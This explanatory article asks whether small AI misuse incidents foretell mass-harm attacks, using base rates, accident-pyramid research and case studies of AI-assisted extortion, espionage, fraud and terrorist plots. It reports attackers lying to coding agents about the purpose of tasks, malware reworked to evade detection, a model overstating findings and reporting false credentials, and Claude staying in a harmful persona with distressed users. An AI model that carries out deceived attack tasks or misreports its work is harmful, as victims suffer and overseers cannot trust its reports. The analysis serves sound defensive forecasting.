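# Small-scale AI misuse as a precursor of mass-harm attacks

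## What it means for a small incident to foretell a large one

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause or prepare harm. Criminals use chatbots and coding agents (programs in which a language model writes and runs software largely by itself) for fraud, hacking and extortion. States use them for espionage, and a few violent extremists have consulted them while planning attacks. Most known cases have done limited harm. Governments and AI developers also fear an AI-assisted attack that kills many people or does very great damage, and analysts study the small cases partly in the hope that they give some warning of one.

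It is hard to say how much warning small incidents give of large ones. In 2025 a criminal used a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare and the emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2025). A group that used a model to help it make and release a disease agent, killing several thousand people, would also be using AI to do work it could not have done alone, or not so fast, though the people, aim, means and scale would all be different. The extortion is evidence of what thieves can now do, but it is much less clear that it is evidence about the disease attack.

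### Where mass harm begins

California law offers a working line between small and large incidents. In September 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 53 (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a model contributes materially, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. The number 50 is a convention. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft used 100, and New York's RAISE Act also started with 100 before adopting California's definitions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Still, a fixed line ensures that people who disagree about the odds are talking about the same kind of event.

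The statute also attaches conditions that a forecaster should drop. For example, it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so it would exclude an AI-assisted attack that a criminal personally directed, even if the attack did two billion dollars of damage. Without these conditions, mass harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one attack.

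The extortion campaign falls far below that threshold. Anthropic put some of the demands at more than $500,000. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the threshold, not counting repairs and lost business. California's wording also covers only a "single incident". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that it has no provision for adding up small events, so many moderate harms never register. That is a fair objection to a reporting law, but the restriction suits a forecast of one very large attack, because a thousand thefts of $1 million each pose a different problem from one theft of $1 billion.

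### Three positions

People who look at the same small cases draw quite different conclusions from them, and most of the disagreement comes down to three positions.

The continuity position, as one might call it, holds that a single process produces events of every size. Many actors try many things with AI. Most attempts fail, some do moderate damage, and occasionally one does far more. An intruder who breaks into 17 organisations one month might use the same skills the next month to break into a supplier that thousands of hospitals depend on. On this view, the size of an event depends largely on luck and the choice of target, and sizes will usually follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If this is right, counting small incidents is a sensible way to learn about large ones. The position depends on large events having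 the same causes as small ones.

The threshold position denies that small incidents foretell large ones. An attack that kills thousands requires an ability that fraud and extortion never test, such as producing a working weapon and physically delivering it. On this view, small incidents carry no information about mass harm until AI systems can supply the missing ability, and once they can, severity may jump with little notice. Regulators partly reason this way. California requires large frontier developers to define thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which directs attention to tests of the model and away from the crime record. The argument is weak because it assumes that only one ability is missing. A large attack usually needs several ingredients, and a group that gathers half of them before it fails has revealed a good deal about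 the risk.

The separate-actors position is that small and large incidents come from different people. An extortionist wants victims who can still pay and little police attention, while someone who wants to kill thousands may never have committed a fraud. If so, a surge in AI-assisted fraud does not foretell a mass-harm attack, and a forecaster should watch extremists and hostile states instead. The argument is much stronger for deaths than for money. A thief has good reason to avoid a massacre but no strong reason to avoid a billion-dollar loss, which a greedy or careless one might cause without meaning to. The two groups can also buy from the same sellers, so tools made for one can reach the other.

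A person might reasonably hold different positions on different kinds of attack, such as the continuity position for computer intrusions and the threshold position for biological weapons.

### Precursors, base rates and likelihood ratios

A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that makes a later, larger one more likely or easier to foresee. The US National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which resulted from a 2003 workshop of specialists from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and medicine, defines precursors more broadly, as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". For the workshop, the organisers proposed a narrower definition, limited to events in the accident chain. They distinguished precursors from near misses, in which almost the whole chain occurs and one more event would have completed it.

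The narrow definition suits a nuclear plant, where analysts can map in advance the chain of events leading to an accident and estimate the accident's probability given that one safety system has failed. No one has such a map for an AI-assisted mass attack, so the looser definition is the useful one here. It also has to be applied more carefully, because almost any bad event can look like a precursor to a worse one.

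A leading indicator is a measure, not an event, that tends to change before the thing being forecast. One candidate is the number of accounts a developer bans each month for seeking help with weapons, but whether it predicts anything has to be tested against evidence.

The base rate is how often an event happens in general, before considering any particular signal. It needs a stated period and class of event, such as attacks above the mass-harm line worldwide in one year. Such attacks happened long before language models existed, so part of the base rate has nothing to do with AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accounts for this in its risk models by separating the harm expected without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible.

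The likelihood ratio is how much more often a signal appears when an attack is coming than when none is. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins it to the base rate:

odds of an attack, given the signal = odds of an attack before the signal × likelihood ratio

A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks. The extortion campaign's ratio for mass killing is probably close to 1, because extortion is profitable and criminals would try it with AI even if no mass attack ever followed. Serious attempts to get a model's help with a weapon of mass killing would be much rarer in a world with no such attack, so their ratio should be higher. A ratio can also be below 1, as when a capable group tries hard with the best available model and fails.

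The three positions imply different values for this ratio. Under the continuity position, it is somewhat above 1 for ordinary incidents, so a steady stream of them adds up. Under the threshold position, it is 1 for almost all incidents and very large for the rare one in which the missing ingredient appears. Under the separate-actors position, it is 1 for crimes committed for profit, and any informative signals would come from people who want to kill.

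Two mistakes are easy to make with the likelihood ratio. One is to count the same evidence several times. Ratios can be multiplied only if the signals are independent of one another, both given that an attack is coming and given that none is, and the 17 victims of one extortionist are much closer to one signal than to seventeen. The other is to look only at signals that preceded disasters, which leaves out the ratio's denominator, the frequency of the signal when nothing follows. The National Academy of Engineering volume warns about hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an accident that observers should have seen it coming. It also describes a practical dilemma in which a reporting system with a low bar produces too many false alarms, while one with a high bar misses significant events, especially those that nobody anticipated.

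### Evidence, cause and lesson

A small incident can be a sign of a large one, and it can also make a large one more or less likely. The Anthropic cases include examples of all three.

The extortion campaign is evidence of later risk because it showed that one person with a coding agent could do work that would otherwise have required a team. Anthropic expects more attacks of this kind. A small incident can also cause later risk, because those who carry it out get practice, others imitate them, and the tools remain available afterwards. In another of Anthropic's cases, a seller with only basic coding skills used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Buyers could then use it without access to Claude. But an incident can also lower later risk, because defenders learn from it. Anthropic banned the accounts,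 built an automated screening tool for the pattern of behaviour it had seen, and passed technical indicators to the authorities.

Small incidents may cause large ones or only be evidence that large ones are likely, and the two cases call for different responses. Suppressing small incidents makes everyone safer if they cause large ones, but if they are only evidence, suppression may do no more than remove the evidence. For example, if a developer polices its service so well that fraudsters move to models they can run on their own computers, its count of misuse falls, but the danger may not. A rising count may mean either more attacks or better detection. When defenders learn quickly, a cluster of small attacks can be evidence both that attackers want to do serious harm and that they are less likely to succeed.

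### The accident pyramid

Industrial safety has already had a version of this debate. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major or lost-time injury. Safety managers came to draw this ratio as a pyramid and to assume that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. The first edition of Heinrich's book stated that all 330 accidents had the same cause, which is the strongest form of the continuity position. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) examined the book's four editions and found little support for the claim. The original data are unavailable. The wording changed without explanation from accidents with the same cause to "similar" accidents, and then to accidents involving the same person. "Major" meant any injury reported to an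 insurer or to the state, so the top of the pyramid did not specifically represent deaths. Later figures also went against the assumption of a proportional decline. As American workplace injury claims declined between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

Small accidents may still help predict large ones even though the ratio between them is not fixed, and the best test in this literature gives mixed results. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Before adjustment, each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a death, and each additional near miss with 1.08 times the odds. After they adjusted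 for hours worked and the other kinds of incident, these figures fell to 1.37 and 1.02, and ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths.

Much of the raw signal therefore came from mine size, since bigger mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. AI incident counts have the same problem, because their growth may reflect little more than a growing number of users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents, but it relies on only three annual data points and an incident index that combines real harms, thwarted attempts and lawsuits. Even a solid finding would concern only how often incidents occur, and the paper acknowledges that the falling ratio of incidents to use does not bear on how losses are distributed.

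Near misses, the least harmful events in the mining data, kept some predictive value when ordinary injuries lost theirs. Yorio and Moore cautiously suggest that this is because the causes of near misses were closer to those of fatal accidents. About three quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which would have killed a miner standing in the wrong place. Manuele, a critic of the pyramid, allows a similar exception: frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a source of high energy is present. Whether a small event foretells a large one therefore depends on whether it contains the mechanism that would do the large harm, and the harm it actually did is a poor measure of that.

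In March 2005, an explosion at a BP oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had been using personal injury rates to judge the safety of its industrial processes, which gave it false confidence, according to a safety advisory from the US Department of Energy (2007). The explosion came from an overfilled distillation tower whose alarms and gauges had gone unrepaired, a hazard that personal injury rates did not measure.

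In AI misuse, the closest equivalent of a near miss is a failed or interrupted attempt at something very harmful, and existing systems handle these incidents worst. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries. Gomez and colleagues tested their own escalation framework on ten incidents, and it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin even though the framework has a criterion for near misses.

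## Collecting cases of AI-assisted fraud, extortion and state intrusion

Because there is no shared system for reporting AI incidents, a record of misuse has to start from what the developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all employ investigators who look for criminals and spies among their users, ban them and write up some of the cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Investigators can read what an attacker typed and see which commands the model ran, which police and victims can seldom do. The investigators know much less about what happened afterwards, such as whether a victim paid.

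AI companies also publish only a selection of the cases they find. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. The published cases are therefore better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of how often they do it. They are easiest to compare by how much of the work the model did, from giving advice to running most of an operation.

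### Advice, drafts and tools

At the low end, the model answers questions, drafts text and improves code, and people do everything else. Most of the attackers in OpenAI's October 2025 report added AI to tools they already had, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), and Russian-language groups among them tried to refine remote-access programs and password stealers. OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities, IT Brew (2025) reported, but that doesn't rule out other gains, such as writing familiar malware faster.

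Google's analysts, who draw on misuse of the company's Gemini model and on break-ins that its incident responders investigate, describe faster change. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware in live operations that used AI to alter its own behaviour while running. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covered productivity gains in reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware development. By May, the group described "industrial-scale" use.

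One specific case is stronger evidence than these judgements about a trend. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who had a working exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its vendor. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit in a wide-scale attack, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. The case did little or no harm, but it is close to a near miss because the attacker already had the means and the plan, though nobody can say how large the attack would have been.

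### Fraud

Fraud needs little technical skill and much of the work is conversation, so it suits a language model. Three of the eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are scams. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* mentions romance fraud and fake legal services, and notes that the tactics are old. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Any one developer may therefore see only part of a scheme.

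The fullest account of AI-run fraud is of GTG-15001, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI. In April 2026 Anthropic found that this group, a China-based app studio, had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio targeted users in the United States, who bought in-app coins to keep talking. It also paid real people to join video calls and follow users on social media, so that suspicious users would meet a human. Each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play. In a few sampled cases, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm but Claude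 stayed in character.

Anthropic does not report how much the users spent in total. To reach a billion dollars, the studio would have needed an average of $40,000 from each of the 25,000 people, which seems very unlikely for a business that sells coins.

North Korean remote workers commit another kind of fraud, using false identities to get jobs at foreign technology companies. Their salaries are meant to fund the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes operators who used Claude to win these jobs and then to do them. Roughly 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and 26% was general programming. They appeared unable to perform basic technical tasks or write a professional message without AI, whereas earlier operators had needed extensive training. Anthropic traced the accounts using public reporting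 and information that other investigators shared privately. Each employer's direct loss is a salary. The fraud is linked to mass harm through the weapons budget, but nobody can trace a particular payment within it.

### The 2025 extortion campaign

In the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, the criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside the victims' networks. The criminal gave it a standing file of preferred methods and a false account of the work's purpose. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords during live break-ins, disguised malicious programs, sorted the stolen files and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and gave victims 48 to 72 hours.

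The victims included healthcare and emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defence contractor. The thief took Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and export-controlled defence documents. Anthropic describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations in a month, but doesn't say how much was paid in ransoms or what first exposed the operation. Besides the screening tool, the company began work on a second detection method so that its standard enforcement would catch similar behaviour, which suggests that its routine checks could have missed the campaign.

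Anthropic's description of the human role has shifted. In August 2025 it stressed that the model had made both tactical and strategic decisions. In November, comparing the same case with a more automated one, it wrote that humans had remained very much in the loop. Both descriptions can be true, since the criminal chose the kind of crime and the methods while the model chose which files to steal.

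The criminal chose to leave the victims' systems running and only threatened to publish their data. Anthropic's published reconstruction of one of the model's working summaries lists encrypting the whole network and destroying the backups among the criminal's options. Doing that to a hospital could interrupt treatment. The case did moderate harm, but the criminal had the means to do much more, and the size of the ransom demands does not reflect that.

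### A Russian espionage group

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how GTG-20006, a well-resourced state service, used the same kind of tool. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies.

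The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which it then spent several days reverse-engineering. It took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and tried to use them to infect the devices of particular guests, especially people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft published its own report on this hotel method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

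AI took part at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files. Most strikingly, the group had agents check whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rework it until they no longer did. Security products work partly by recognising known malware, and a spy service whose tools were recognised used to have to spend effort rebuilding them. Anthropic says that such attackers can now, "at least in theory", stay ahead of defenders' updates. People still made each targeting decision, and otherwise mostly revised the agents' instructions.

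Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say how it found them. The harm is the loss of secrets during a war, which is serious but hard to express in dollars.

### GTG-1002 and the dispute over autonomy

The best-known case is older and more automated. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

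The group used orchestration software, which lets a model carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction. An operator entered a target, and the software divided the stages among several copies of Claude Code, which mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. A person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one break-in, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In one theft from a database, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

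The operators misled the model about the purpose of the work, and the deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. The harm may have outlasted the bans, because the group appears to have handed its access to other teams for longer use. The model overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

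Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that other organisations therefore could not check whether they too had been victims. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, or how often people had to step in. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose an American service that was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted the publicity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture"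 were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, conceded part of this. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that people had built the software framework, that this was the hardest part, and that the operation was not fully automatic. He estimated that without AI the work would have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, but not with the public.

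The 80 to 90% figure therefore describes the work done after the framework existed. Anthropic inferred it from the speed and volume of requests, and nobody outside the company has been able to check it. The objections weaken the claim about autonomy more than the claim that a campaign took place. They don't undermine Klein's estimate, which is more useful to a forecaster because it concerns how many skilled people an attacker needs. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number it targeted.

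### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several clusters of suspected affiliates, together labelled GTG-50014, who seemed to work separately with their own tools. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in them. The same operator ran an online shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police.

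The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a ransom payment. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, the attacker reached the data of thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

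The attacks also became faster. One intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Operators often did not understand the network they were in. They gave the model a general goal, and it examined the systems, wrote the scripts and kept going until it had what they wanted. Some of this activity used AI access keys stolen from the victims, which made the traffic look like that of legitimate customers. Anthropic detected and banned the accounts and worked with the authorities and the victims, but it does not report how much ransom was paid or how much the clean-up cost.

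The continuity position expects ordinary intruders to hit a widely used supplier sooner or later, and criminals using AI have now reached thousands of organisations through one supplier. They stole data but did not shut anything down, so the case supports the position's claim about reach and leaves its claim about severity open. The most worrying detail is unconfirmed. The operators who broke into an energy company said they could remotely set how much current flowed through car chargers in its customers' homes. If this is true, people who wanted money had gained control of a physical system, apparently during a routine search for data.

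### Attacks that run unattended

Google reported the most automated case in November 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the main case, a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". It watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out which weakness each fix repaired, and attacked systems, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Google used victim data on the attackers' server to identify the targets as French websites in media, entertainment and education. It inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, and named no group or state.

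Someone still had to set the system up, and the configuration file contains instructions for that person. The tools also left plenty of traces for investigators. Otto does not report what the victims lost. The case matters because it is a second company's evidence that attackers can automate an intrusion from end to end. About a year earlier, in GTG-1002, operators still approved each major step. Google also saw attackers use freely available attack frameworks to target a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

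### Whether sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best evidence is an operation that would have looked like the work of a team a year or two earlier. In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), attacked European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. Working alone with Claude, this person got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. The hacktivist then built a search engine on the dark web that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

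The spread of public frameworks also supports the claim. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest human task in GTG-1002. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that freely downloadable software reproduced much of that framework, and that several of the operators Anthropic had caught were using such software or something derived from it. Google has also seen this kind of tool, so the evidence does not come from Anthropic alone.

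The first objection to the claim is that the attackers may already have been skilled. GTG-20006 appears to be a Russian state service with its own malware, and ShinyHunters was already notorious. The two students behind GTG-10007, another of Anthropic's cases, are often described as undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Nobody has measured how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand, but this person had a custom-built scanner and used a previously undocumented flaw, so the label "hacktivist" shouldn't be taken to mean unskilled.

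The word "sophisticated" is also ambiguous. Anthropic itself writes that the attacks were familiar ones, using stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, and that the change was in the economics. On that reading, a sophisticated attack is one that covers many victims quickly, which used to require many workers. AI supplied the labour, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. The selection of cases also favours the claim, because a report on notable cases will not include the beginners who tried the same thing and failed.

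There is good evidence that attackers now need fewer people. The evidence that they need less skill is weaker, and the clearest examples, the North Korean workers and the ransomware seller with basic coding ability, did not involve complicated break-ins. If AI mainly replaces labour, the number of campaigns should rise faster than the harm each one can do. Anthropic expects roughly this, writing that autonomy lowers an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, and that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. The recorded cases may also understate what is possible, because Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and its intrusion cases therefore involve weaker ones.

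### Damage and deaths

None of the accounts of these intrusions reports a death. The damage consists of stolen secrets, exposed personal records, extortion and the cost of repair. The largest reported demand came from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Even the higher sum is only 0.25% of $1 billion. Losses could be much larger than the demands, because a breach that affects thousands of companies could cost them far more in investigation and repair than any thief would ask for. None of the accounts adds up those costs.

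The absence of reported deaths is reasonable evidence that none of these operations caused an obvious disaster, such as a hospital or power network failing for days, but weaker evidence that they caused no indirect deaths. A developer can see a model copy patient files but not whether a clinic later delayed someone's treatment. The Russian theft of drone technology took place during a war in which drones kill people every day, but an AI company's records would not show whether the stolen designs helped Russian forces kill someone.

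## Collecting cases of AI in violent plots and weapons projects

AI developers can watch a break-in happen on their own systems, but they rarely see what a violent user does after closing the chat window. Evidence about AI in shootings, bombings and weapons projects therefore comes mostly from police and researchers who study plots, former members of armed groups, and testers who pose as terrorists. It is good evidence that violent people use chatbots, but much weaker evidence of uplift, the extra speed, scale or success that an actor gains from AI compared with the tools available without it. This is because hardly anyone can observe how the same plot would have gone without a chatbot.

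### Plots in Europe and North America

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack out of extremist conviction. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the potential planning, and released few other details. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with this case. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, published the analysis in October 2026. It covers only Europe and North America, and only the use of generative AI in operations, so it leaves out the many militants and sympathisers who use AI to make or spread propaganda. This restriction is useful for forecasting, since a group can produce propaganda without getting closer to an attack.

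The analysis reports that ICCT had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, but it examines twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. Both figures can be right, for example if the twelfth plot dates from before 2025. Either way, the rate is about one known plot every two months, and the difference is too small to matter for a forecast.

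A plot enters such a collection only if someone uncovers it, finds the chatbot conversations and discloses them. The collection misses plots that police never discover, those in which nobody searches the suspect's phone, and those whose details the authorities keep secret. The number of cases can also overstate AI's contribution because, like other counts of AI incidents, it will rise with the number of chatbot users even if AI gives plotters no advantage.

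An arrest can end a plot before anyone is hurt, but some AI users have carried out attacks. Gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports a bombing case outside the regions that ICCT studied. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, found that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

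It is hard to tell whether AI made a difference in these attacks. The New Delhi finding shows that the research came before the explosion, but bombers did research before chatbots existed. Better evidence would be a record of the chatbot getting the plotters past a step where they had been stuck. A chatbot can probably help less with a shooting than with a bombing. It can help a gunman choose a time and place, but the gun works the same way without its advice.

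AI might also affect how many people want to attack. ICCT cites research arguing that features of chatbots tend to reinforce radicalisation, and other work on grievances that AI could create, such as through job losses. If this is right, AI could make attacks more frequent without making any single attack larger. A count of plots can't distinguish this effect from AI making attackers more capable.

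### What former Boko Haram members said

The most detailed account of AI use inside an armed group comes from a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. The movement has split into two factions, one of which is now Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the study in July 2026. Interviewees said the group used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

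The interviewees described AI as part of the organisation. Both factions used it for help with weapons, planning, operational security and reviews after missions. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's description of specialised units and internal training. If the interviewees were right, the study substantially corrects the view of most analysts, who had thought jihadist groups were slow to adopt AI.

According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, ISWAP has used AI since 2023, and its fighters asked how to operate captured weapons, improve drone-delivered explosives and plan raids. One former member said that AI-assisted analysis had taught the group to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle in place of large numbers of fighters. An experienced military adviser could have taught them the same thing, but few insurgents have one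 on call, and insurgents with better tactics can kill more people without any new weapon.

The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy. But ISWAP fighters still needed dangerous practice when the group used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that they could clear trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

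MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) draws on 57 interviews with 27 people who had left the movement and were willing to talk. Juelich explains that people are generally reluctant to discuss the subject and that almost a decade of work on Boko Haram made the interviews possible. The trust built over that time gave the study access that few researchers could get, but it also limited who could take part. The participants are not a random sample of the movement's fighters, and repeat interviews with the same person are not independent accounts. Interviewees may misremember, exaggerate to interest a researcher, or play down their own part, and they may not know what the group has done since they left.

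The testimony is strongest on what people did, such as which tools they used and who trained them, because several interviewees can confirm the same fact. It is weaker on how much the tools helped. A fighter who successfully used a captured weapon after asking a chatbot about it may sincerely credit the chatbot, though a comrade might have worked out how to use the weapon the next day. Juelich acknowledges the limits of her research. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), she finds that AI may at present help terrorist groups only with attack planning and troubleshooting.

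Some former members also said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich treats this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, while stressing that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". The case matters for a forecast because it combines intent, organisation and access to AI, and most of the individual plotters fall short on at least one of these. But it doesn't show that the group has asked a model for help with such weapons, successfully or not, so a forecast can't lower the odds of an attack on the grounds that the group tried and failed.

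### The missile project in Yemen

Building a missile is a better test of the threshold position than planning a shooting, because the hard part is the engineering. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, ABC News reported. The company's September report covers seven areas of harm, including conventional weapons development and biological misuse, where making a weapon takes different skills.

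The Yemen case is close to a near miss in the industrial safety sense, since the people involved were working on a weapon that could kill many people. It is the only case here with a known outcome in which people asked AI for help with a major weapon system. They did not get the missile they wanted, so AI help was not enough, at least for these users with these models.

The last condition makes these cases less reassuring. According to Anthropic, these users, like the intruders, had models weaker than Fable and Mythos. The company also disrupted the activity in every case it published. When a project fails because the developer closed the accounts, rather than because its engineers could not solve a problem, the failure is evidence about safeguards and not about the limits of AI help. The same users might have got further on a model that nobody was monitoring.

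Success would not necessarily have created a new danger either, because the ability to fire missiles already existed in Yemen, where the Houthi movement has done so for years. Uplift would be largest for a group with no state supplier and no experienced engineers.

### The GAO's test of four chatbots

At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, examined how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as attackers in covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and tested each platform once. GAO published the results that November as *Artificial Intelligence*.

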